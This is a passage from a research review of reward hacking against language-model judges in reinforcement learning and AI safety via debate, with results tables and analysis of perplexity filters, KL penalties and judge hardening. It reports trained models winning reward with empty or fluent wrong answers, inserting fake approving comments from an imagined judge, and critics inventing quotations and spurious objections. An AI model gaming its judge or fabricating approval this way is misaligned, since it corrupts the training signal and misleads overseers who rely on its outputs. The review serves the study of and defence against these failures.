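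Li and colleagues trained three judges to resist these strings, using 10,000 examples for each judge. Half were correct answers in untidy forms, which the judge should accept. The other half were wrong and split roughly equally among strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and strings set inside plausible sentences. The training strings came from models in the judge's own family, such as Llama or Qwen, and the held-out strings came from other families.

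In one version of the training, they drew strings at random. In another, they sorted the strings into nine types and gave each type equal weight. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one string worked:

| Judge | Training | Strings used in training | Held-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | none | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge | random | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge | equal by type | 0.2% | 10.0% |
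| Qwen3-30B | none | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | random | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | equal by type | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | none | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | random | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | equal by type | 2.9% | 0.6% |

All the hardened judges still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers, though these were in the same format as the training examples.

After training on a random sample of strings, Omni-Judge rejected every string it had seen but was no better at rejecting the others. Two of the nine string types made up 230 of the 265 training strings. On the mixed-subject questions, 99% of the successful attacks with held-out strings used a type that was almost absent from the training set.

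The choice of strings could even make the judge worse. Training Omni-Judge on ten strings spread across the types cut its acceptance rate on held-out strings to 4.0%, but training it on the ten most effective strings raised the rate to 98.2%. Fifty strings, mostly of two types, gave 99.9%. Five strings gave 1.3%, but that judge also rejected one correct answer in six. Li and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. They trained only one judge per setting, so chance may explain some of the jumps, and Qwen2.5-RLVR showed no such pattern. Still, the figures show that a judge can get perfect results on its training strings and fail almost completely on others.

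They also tested the hardened judges on 3,954 strings from a fresh search. Acceptance was 12.3% for Omni-Judge with equal weighting and 31.0% with random sampling. For Qwen3-30B it was 10.3%, up from 0.4% on the earlier held-out set. The new set was several times larger, which gives each question more chances to fail, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the new strings were individually stronger.

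In another test, each hardened judge generated the strings used to attack it. None of 50 attempts fooled Omni-Judge, and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence because 50 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and strings generated this way had rarely fooled Omni-Judge even before hardening. On Qwen2.5-RLVR, 18 of 685 attempts succeeded. Fifteen of those imitated part of the judge's prompt, which cleaning the input might prevent, and one was a correct answer.

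### Rewards from the original and the hardened judge

Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Qwen3-30B as the only source of reward. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each run produced 8,000 answers and counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K, while no runs collapsed with the hardened judge.

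The median number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 168 to 40 on MATH and from 86 to 17 on GSM8K. The averages fell further, from 655 to 42 and from 665 to 27, but they are dominated by a few extreme runs, including a GSM8K run in which the original judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers. The counts are approximate because the check treated an answer as correct if the right result appeared anywhere in it.

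Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrong answers it accepted were empty. A perplexity filter can't score an empty answer because there are no tokens to average over, but a one-line rule could reject it. The hardened judge accepted 74 empty answers in its 20 runs, compared with 11,594 for the original. Wrong acceptances of non-empty answers fell much less, from about 1,600 to about 600.

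A rule against empty answers might not have been enough, though. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) blocked a single string, and models found other exploits.

The hardened judge did not prevent every kind of degeneration. In two of its ten MATH runs, the model's answers had shrunk to an average of fewer than 30 words by the end, compared with five of ten runs with the original judge. The size of the model being trained also mattered. In three MATH runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, the original judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers, all below the threshold for collapse.

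Tests that use only fixed strings can miss a judge's weaknesses. When Li and colleagues tried their strings on General-Verifier, another specialised judge, it accepted less than 4% of wrong answers, far fewer than Qwen3-30B did. But when they used it as the reward, all five training runs collapsed, and about half of the answers in each run were wrong but accepted. When General-Verifier marked unfinished solutions, it filled in the missing results itself and then approved the solutions. An unfinished solution can be ordinary mathematical prose up to the point where it stops, so a perplexity filter would have little to detect.

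Li and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement results are an upper bound and that their training runs cover only one algorithm and only mathematics. For the judge used in those runs, random sampling worked as well as equal sampling, so the runs support hardening in general but not the equal weighting of types. A comparison using Omni-Judge was inconclusive because the small model never produced the strings that this judge still accepted. The nine types may also miss strings that exploit future prompt formats. Zhao and colleagues restricted their training fragments to the openings of solutions and suggest studying later phrases, such as claims to have checked the work. Neither group tested hardening on a judge that chooses between two answers, as a debate judge does.

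## What models learn when they are trained against a judge

In Li and colleagues' training runs, the models found empty answers on their own. A debater in training can likewise learn only from text that it happens to write and the judge happens to reward, so a perplexity filter is useful during training only if this process produces improbable text.

### Fluent wrong solutions

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After initial training on 2,000 worked solutions, the models solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. Wang then trained them with GRPO against a frozen judge that saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward increased with how strongly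 it leaned towards yes.

Wang trained the smaller model against seven judges and the larger one against five. In 11 of these 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the model being trained. Each pair had two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps. Wang used no KL penalty, a common reward term that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, so only the judge's verdict could discourage strange text.

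The table shows seven of the pairs. An answer counts as accepted if its score reaches the level that 80% of the model's correct answers reached before the training.

| Judge | Model trained | Test accuracy, start → step 150 | Test answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong-answer acceptance rate in training, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
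| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. No pair's average test accuracy rose by more than 3.7 points, which is about one standard error.

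The judge may not be the reason the smaller model's accuracy stayed flat. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), but the smaller one gained only 2.2 (−1.5 to 5.9). The training may have been too short for the smaller model, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell so far under the weaker judges.

The larger model produced one of the accepted answers at step 57, with the 7B Qwen judge. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the sum is 41. The judge gave the answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

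A perplexity filter would have little to detect here, because the only suspicious token is the total. Suppose a reference model that can add gives "31" a probability of one in a thousand, or 6.9 nats. In a ten-token window whose other tokens average 3 nats, this raises the average to 3.4 nats and the perplexity from 20 to about 30. Even if the probability were one in a million, the window's perplexity would be only about 59.

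Wang read 20 accepted wrong answers from each of 11 pairs, and a language model classified the first error in each:

| First error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation | 127 |
| Arithmetic slip | 54 |
| Misread number or relation | 28 |
| None: the answer was correct but the marking program misread it | 5 |
| Disputable reference answer | 4 |
| Other | 2 |

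The wrong answers were fluent, confident solutions, and Wang saw no token-level tricks in them. A sample of 20 could miss a trick that only a few answers used, but a trick responsible for most of the acceptances would have shown up. Length didn't explain the acceptances either, because in these 11 pairs the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected (for example, 124 tokens against 146 with the 3B Qwen judge).

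The judge in the twelfth pair, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accepted 97% of wrong answers that were cut off at the 256-token limit. It accepted finished wrong answers just as readily, so the model trained against it gained nothing by leaving answers unfinished.

### Why training found bad arithmetic first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes. Before this training, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of the models' wrong answers, so almost every batch contained a wrong solution that earned a good reward.

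One problem asks for the population of a city, and the correct answer is 12,000. Wang had two sampled answers from the smaller model before training, both short, fluent and wrong. The 3B judge accepted one of them with a score of 0.32. At step 22 the model gave another short wrong answer, which scored 0.68. The model already made this kind of mistake before training, and training made it more convincing to the judge.

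An optimised suffix is much harder to find this way. A suffix of ten tokens, each with a surprisal of 10 nats, has a probability of e^−100, about 4 in 10^44. Wang's longest runs produced 16,000 answers, so the chance that any of them contained a particular suffix like this was effectively zero. A phrase that the model used once in a thousand answers would have come up about 16 times.

Training might still arrive at gibberish. If a single odd token raised the reward a little, training would make it more common, and a second odd token could then raise the reward further. But each intermediate step would have to raise the reward by itself. An automated search, by contrast, can test suffixes that the model would never write.

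A less visible change in format may have helped some wrong answers get past the judge. The models had learned to put their final result after a row of hash signs. When trained against a three-billion-parameter Llama judge, they shifted towards "The answer is", a common phrase in Llama's own answers. In one run, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% in the old one. Wang made this comparison after the fact, so it is only suggestive. If the new format did help, a filter for improbable text can't catch the change, because the new wording is more ordinary than the old.

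When the smaller model was trained, the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 37% for the 7B Qwen judge, 67% for the 8B Llama judge and 85% for the 7B OLMo judge. Size alone was a poor predictor of which judge family would resist hacking. Across the 12 pairs of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were hacked less (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The true uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests because the pairs share judges and models.

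In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied models trained on their own judgments instead of a separate judge's. According to Wang's summary, the judge's pass rate on GSM8K again rose while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also missed the errors. Such shared weaknesses would make a second judge less useful for checking the first one's verdict.

### Debate and a single-player baseline

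Kenton and colleagues used much stronger models. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the debate version, the generator and the critic could both reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw. In the baseline, the judge read the solution with no critic. A third version rewarded the generator directly for matching the correct result, to show roughly how much the model could learn.

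Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct results as reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and using the correct results as reward.

After accuracy peaked, the baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It declined steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate. This stability matters more than debate's two-point lead at the peak, because on a task with no known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training the baseline.

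Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A second experiment gives better evidence that the arguments themselves helped. It used a weakened judge that couldn't reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Debate with a rebuttal from the generator was more stable than debate without one, and both did better than the baseline. The results come from only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct results as reward.

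The baseline generator learned to produce bad mathematics and to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one printed example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile, in that order, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. In the generator's solution, any of the first seven letters might remain and letter 9 is always typed first, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible orders.

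Letter 9 might already be typed, or it might arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The generator then added approving remarks from an imagined critic and judge, and the real judge accepted the answer.

This trick is reusable, unlike the separate mistakes in Wang's runs, but it still consists of words. Much of the example is clipped, repetitive English, so a strict filter might flag parts of it, though Kenton and colleagues didn't measure its perplexity. Removing passages labelled as the judge's would be a more direct defence, although a generator could learn to drop the labels.

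Under debate, the generator stopped showing this behaviour late in training, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues instead showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, and the model hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. Raina and colleagues' fixed phrases had worked poorly on judges that compare texts, but that resistance didn't carry over when a model was trained against the judge.

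### Long critiques and spurious objections

The critic was harder to control than the generator. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without a length limit, long critiques won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The critic also had an advantage because it saw the solution before replying, while the generator had to write a solution that would survive any objection.

The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to the number of words over it. All three limits gave similar accuracy. Unlike a perplexity filter, a word count measures the problem directly.

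A word limit also leaves less room for honest explanation. Exposing an error that depends on several earlier steps may take more than 150 words, particularly when the judge can't solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but don't measure how many valid objections the limit prevented.

A short critique can be enough when the flaw is local. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the generator had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. Its proposed minimum required those numbers to be the three roots of a cubic equation. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real root at that value, so no such numbers exist. The judge correctly ruled against the solution.

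Other critiques were less helpful. By default, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward depended on the generator losing, and by late training it rarely conceded. It found real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When its critiques were 150 words long, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question.

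Kenton and colleagues accept some false objections from the critic, because they would keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. In their view, a false objection is harmful only if it distorts the generator's reward enough to teach it the wrong thing.

Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a similar set-up, in which models were trained to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and this hacking got worse as training went on.

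Kenton and colleagues point to differences in difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this lack of room for improvement is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model had more to learn in both roles. The two experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

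A generator can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to reject most solutions, so that the judge accepts only 20% of correct ones and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions then get no reward, but they are still four times as likely to be rewarded as wrong ones, so training still favors correctness. If the critic got the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, training would no longer favor correct ones.

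Whether the judge checks an objection therefore matters a great deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on code and logic problems, without any training. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts, and the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two pairings, neither condition held and the critic made no difference. Five pairings are too few to tell whether these conditions or the models' general ability explain the results.

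A critic that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones may still struggle to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the correct labels, using solutions from a frozen generator. It learned to classify the solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Filtering out manipulative text wouldn't fix either problem.

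### The KL penalty as a price on improbable text

The penalty that Wang left out is related to a perplexity filter, but it acts on the model during training instead of on each finished text. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before the training. The model then tries to maximise

E[r] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the judge's reward, E is the average over texts y that the model writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It can be split into two parts:

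KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] = −E[log π_ref(y)] − H(π)

The first part is the average number of nats that the reference model assigns to a whole text, which for a text of n tokens is n times its log-perplexity. The second part subtracts the entropy H(π), a measure of how varied the model's writing is. The model is therefore penalized for concentrating on text that the reference would seldom write, but not for unpredictable text if it is only as unpredictable as the reference.

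Suppose a model adopts one fixed habit and otherwise writes exactly as the reference does. The habit costs the negative log of the probability that the reference would have done the same. With a reward between 0 and 1, some examples are:

| Habit in every answer | Cost in nats | Lost reward at β = 0.01 | Lost reward at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-token suffix at 10 nats per token | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
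| An opening phrase that the reference uses one time in 20 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| A wrong solution that the reference writes one time in four | 1.4 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

At β = 0.01, the penalty for the suffix equals the largest possible gain in reward, so adding it can't produce a net gain. At β = 0.001, it produces a net gain if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1. The penalties for the phrase and the wrong solution are small at both values of β.

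The penalty also limits how far training can shift the model. With a penalty of this form, the optimal policy gives each text a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). If the reward lies between 0 and 1, no text can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a suffix with a starting probability of e^−100 remains practically impossible, but a phrase that the reference uses once in a thousand answers could become routine.

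The penalty has an advantage over a whole-text filter because it adds up nats instead of averaging them. The suffix adds 100 nats whether it follows 20 tokens or 1,000, so a long argument can't dilute its effect. The penalty also has no threshold that honest text might cross.

But the penalty discourages learning as well as manipulation. When a model learns to calculate a three-digit result, it incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats, the same amount that a filter assigns to the number when its reference model can only guess it. A penalty strong enough to rule out every odd string would also slow down the learning of mathematics.

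Wang trained without this pressure but still measured the KL divergence from the starting model. When the 0.5B model had reduced the 3B Qwen judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 30%, the divergence was only 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer. If one particular 100-nat suffix had driven the change, at most about one answer in 13 could have contained it. That is too few to explain the extra acceptances, which agrees with what Wang saw in the answers.

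The text probably became easier to predict as well. By the definition of KL divergence, the text's average log-perplexity under the starting model equals the trained model's entropy per token plus its divergence from the starting model per token. For the 1.5B model with the 3B judge, entropy fell by 0.51 nats per token after 50 steps. Wang doesn't give the divergence for that pair, but with the 7B judge it was at most 15.8 nats per answer at a similar stage, or about 0.16 per token for a 100-token answer. If the two pairs diverged by similar amounts, log-perplexity fell by about 0.35 nats and perplexity by about 30%.

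A likely cause is sharpening, Wang's term for a model's random samples moving closer to its most probable answer. In the same pair, the accuracy of random samples rose by 23 points, while the accuracy of the most probable answer changed by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Rewarding correct answers directly also produced sharpening. Training can therefore make both honest and misleading answers more predictable.

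### Larger models, longer runs and other subjects

Wang's largest trained model had 1.5 billion parameters. The judges had at most eight billion and gave their verdicts in a single token, without reasoning first. Training ran for at most 250 steps on one set of arithmetic problems. A more capable model might find tricks that the two trained models couldn't. A judge that reasons before answering might catch wrong sums, which would make bad arithmetic less rewarding relative to other tricks. Wang cites an experiment outside mathematics in which models trained against reasoning judges did well partly by producing adversarial outputs.

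Longer training could also favour tricks that work on every question. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct results did. They suggest that a judge's errors vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. In their baseline, imitation of the judge spread to almost every answer, as one would expect of such a trick. A meaningless string that worked on every question would have the same advantage if the model came across it.

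Mathematics also lets a critic point to a specific error, such as a wrong sum. In a debate about a policy or the quality of an essay, there may be no such error to find, and both sides can write persuasive text that nobody can check against a known result. Kenton and colleagues expect judges in these debates to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. Their judge and debaters also came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots that a different judge would not have.

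## What a filter could and could not do in a debate

No published experiment appears to have tested a perplexity filter between two debaters and their judge. We have to infer its likely performance from the tests on jailbreaks, emails and single answers, and from calculations with assumed rates.

### Six manipulated turns in six thousand

In a debate of six turns, three from each side, a filter could score every turn before the judge reads it. It should score only the text meant for the judge, not private reasoning of the kind Kenton and colleagues allowed their debaters.

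Suppose that 1,000 of these debates contain six manipulated turns, each in a different debate, and that the filter detects 95% of manipulated turns and flags 5% of clean ones. It catches about six manipulated turns but flags about 300 of the 5,994 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. If the flags are independent, the filter flags at least one of the six turns in about 26% of clean debates (1 − 0.95^6).

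A higher threshold reduces the false alarms:

| Filter false positive rate per turn | Clean turns flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Clean debates with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 1.9% | 26% |
| 1% | 60 | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 49% | 0.6% |

The table uses the same 95% detection rate throughout, which is generous to the filter because a higher threshold usually misses more strings. Boreiko and colleagues set their n-gram limit to flag 0.1% of clean text, and token searches adapted to that limit lost little effectiveness.

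In practice, flags would also cluster by subject. Suppose a fifth of the debates are about mathematics or code, and the filter flags 20% of clean turns in those debates but only 1.25% elsewhere. The overall rate is still 5%, so an operator who looked only at that rate would miss that the filter flags at least one turn in 74% of the clean technical debates, compared with 7% of the others.

Separate thresholds for each subject would even out the false alarm rates, but the filter would then miss more strings in technical debates. Giving the reference model more context may also help. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side replies that Lemma 23.8 follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. A reference model given only the reply has little basis for predicting those numbers. Given the relevant pages as well, it should predict them much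 more easily.

If training makes a trick more common, a larger share of flags will be correct, reaching half once 5% of turns are manipulated. A rise in the number of flags could also serve as a warning. Among 6,000 clean turns, the filter would flag about 300, give or take 17. Six manipulated turns would be too few to stand out from that variation, but 60 would bring the total to about 354, which would rarely happen by chance. This works only if the operator knows the normal flag rate for the same mix of subjects.

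### What to do with a flagged turn

An operator could delete the flagged passage, ask for a rewrite, make the debater forfeit the turn, or send it to a person.

A wrong deletion can reverse the verdict. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the filter wrongly removes Bob's answer, the judge picks Alaska. Such debates are short because they follow a single line of argument, so Bob has made no other argument the judge could use.

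Rewriting a flagged argument does less damage than rejecting it. An honest debater can often make the same point in other words, while an adversarial suffix will usually stop working once reworded. A wrong flag then uses some extra computation and may lose some precision. Equations take more room in words, so a debater with a word limit might have to drop a step. Exact quotations are harder to handle. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a source that is too large for the judge to read, which works only if the revealed part can't be a lie, and a paraphrase would lose that guarantee.

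The operator would also have to limit the number of rewrites. If the filter had a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, a manipulative debater with three attempts would have a 14% chance of getting one through.

Under a forfeit rule, a wrong flag can make a debater lose, whatever the judge thought of the arguments. Suppose each side writes three turns, and a debater forfeits if the filter flags any of its turns and none of its opponent's. The honest side argues in algebra, and the filter flags 10% of its turns. The dishonest side writes plain prose, and the filter flags 2%. The honest side would then forfeit about a quarter of debates, and the dishonest side about 4%.

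Forfeits are also a poor deterrent for a debater that expects to lose. Irving and colleagues point out that when only winning counts, a player who is behind has a reason to gamble. A string that the filter catches 95% of the time still reaches the judge one time in twenty, and if the debater is caught, it only loses a debate it expected to lose anyway.

Sending flagged turns to a person protects both debaters but takes the reviewer's time. In the example with 1,000 debates, about 270 would contain a flag. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* gave participants 15 minutes to judge one debate and answer questions about it. At that pace, a reviewer would need about 67 hours to find six manipulated turns. Reading only the flagged turns would take far less time, because gibberish is much quicker to recognise, but the reviewer would then be checking for odd strings instead of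 judging the debate.

A rewrite followed by human review looks like the best combination. If the filter flagged one in five honest turns again after the rewrite, a person would have about 60 clean turns to read instead of 300. Irving and colleagues already planned to show some debates to both a person and the model that predicts the person's verdict, to measure how well they agree. That sample could include flagged debates, but it should also include unflagged ones, because the filter would not flag readable manipulation.

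### Relying on the opponent

Irving and colleagues hoped that an opponent could win by pointing out a strange string, in which case a debate might not need a filter. Kenton and colleagues' results give this some support. The baseline generator filled its answers with fake judge comments, but when a critic was present, these disappeared late in training. However, those comments were readable, so a critic could explain what was wrong with them.

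An optimised suffix is different because it may affect the judge regardless of what the rebuttal says. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie applies to statements that can be true or false. A meaningless string makes no such statement, so the opponent has nothing to refute and can only ask the judge to ignore it. The string is still in the judge's input, and the judge may be unable to ignore it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, acknowledges that its simplified models leave out a similar possibility, that a debater finds a bug in the debate's software or a comparable "bug" in a human judge.

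An experiment could settle whether a filter adds much beyond a complaint about the adversarial string for a given judge. It would run the same debates with the string, with the string and a complaint, and with the string removed. If the complaint restored the verdicts reached without the string, a filter would add little. The answer might differ for a hardened judge, which may already ignore many known strings.

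The opponent also needs a chance to reply, and when debaters alternate, nobody replies to the last turn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has debaters speak simultaneously in each round, so two of the six turns, both in the final round, go unanswered. A filter can score unanswered turns like any others.

Training can weaken an opponent's ability to spot tricks. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies, and then lose for a while to a debater that starts lying again. A fixed filter would not have this problem. But if it removed strings before the opponent saw them, the opponent would get no practice at spotting them, so it's better to put the filter only in front of the judge.

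An opponent may also complain falsely. Some critics in Kenton and colleagues' study invented quotations, and a debater could similarly call honest algebra gibberish. The operator could therefore act only when the filter flags a turn and the opponent, without seeing the filter's result, also complains about it. Suppose the opponent complains about 90% of manipulated turns and 10% of clean ones, independently of the filter. The operator would then catch about five of the six manipulated turns and wrongly act on about 30 clean ones instead of 300. In practice the two checks wouldn't be fully independent, because a page of dense notation could trigger both.

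### Penalising flagged turns in training

Deducting reward whenever the filter flags a turn should teach debaters not to write strange strings, but it also teaches them what the filter lets through.

Suppose a debater's reward is its chance of winning, minus 0.5 for a flagged turn. Ordinary prose has a 5% chance of a flag. The table shows how three other kinds of turn would compare with it:

| Kind of turn | Change in chance of winning | Chance of a flag | Change in expected reward |
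|---|---|---|---|
| Turn with an optimised suffix | +0.30 | 95% | −0.15 |
| Turn with a readable trick | +0.10 | 5% | +0.10 |
| Honest algebra, no more persuasive than prose | 0 | 20% | −0.075 |

The penalty removes the incentive to use the suffix, but it does not deter the readable trick, and it also discourages the algebra. At the rates from the 1,000 debates, about 98% of penalties would fall on clean turns, so debaters would learn mostly from the filter's mistakes.

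No one has tested a filter in debate training, but results without one suggest that training already pushes models towards readable manipulation. Wang saw no token-level tricks among the wrong answers that fooled the judges, and Zhou found that models trained on their own verdicts became more convincing without becoming more correct. In runs like these, a penalty would have had few such tricks to suppress and would have mostly affected honest text.

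The penalty also changes the debaters' incentives. If one side loses reward and the other doesn't gain it, the game is no longer zero-sum, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that debaters may then benefit from cooperating at the expense of accuracy. If the opponent gains it, each side has a reason to draw the other into writing text that the filter flags. An honest debater might have to choose between leaving an algebraic objection unanswered and risking a flag by answering it.

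Leaving flagged debates out of the training data would avoid an explicit penalty. If 26% of clean debates were flagged, the developer would have to run about 36% more debates to keep the same number. The loss would fall mainly on technical subjects. In the example with separate rates, the filter would remove 74% of the clean technical debates. Debaters would still learn only from text that passes the filter, so this option would weaken the selection for readable manipulation but not end it.

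A developer who uses one filter in training could keep a second, with a different reference model, for monitoring only. Once training has pushed debaters to avoid flags, a low flag rate on the training filter no longer shows that they have stopped using adversarial strings. The second filter would be a more independent check, though neither would detect manipulation written in fluent text.

### Ordinary arguments that mislead people and models

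A filter that removed every strange string would still let ordinary arguments reach the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested how rhetoric affects human judges. Two language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In the manipulated versions, one side used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, extra length, or an early framing meant to anchor the judge's opinion.

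Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect. The rhetoric shifted choices towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates for the four strategies ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure perplexity. Since all four strategies produce readable English, a filter would be unlikely to flag them, except perhaps some of the jargon.

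The average may overstate the effect of rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one of six language models. The result also provides little evidence about whether an opponent could undo the effect, because the researchers rewrote the manipulated side's turns but left the other side's replies as they were, so nobody responded to the rhetoric.

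Only 88 participants, 30% of those who read a manipulated debate, correctly identified the side that was using the rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This suggests that noticing the rhetoric weakens its effect, but participants were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

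Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a more hopeful result for people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The human experiments had 507 participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers balanced the group so that about half began with a false belief about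 the general topic. People who instead questioned a single model arguing for one answer did not improve; their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The results for language models were mixed. The table shows the main debate condition for people and for six of the models, which the researchers had not told to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
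| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant.

People's accuracy improved the most, but five of the six models were more accurate than people both before and after the debate. The researchers think many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left the debate little to add. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these models would do on questions whose answers couldn't have been in their training data, and those questions matter most for supervision.

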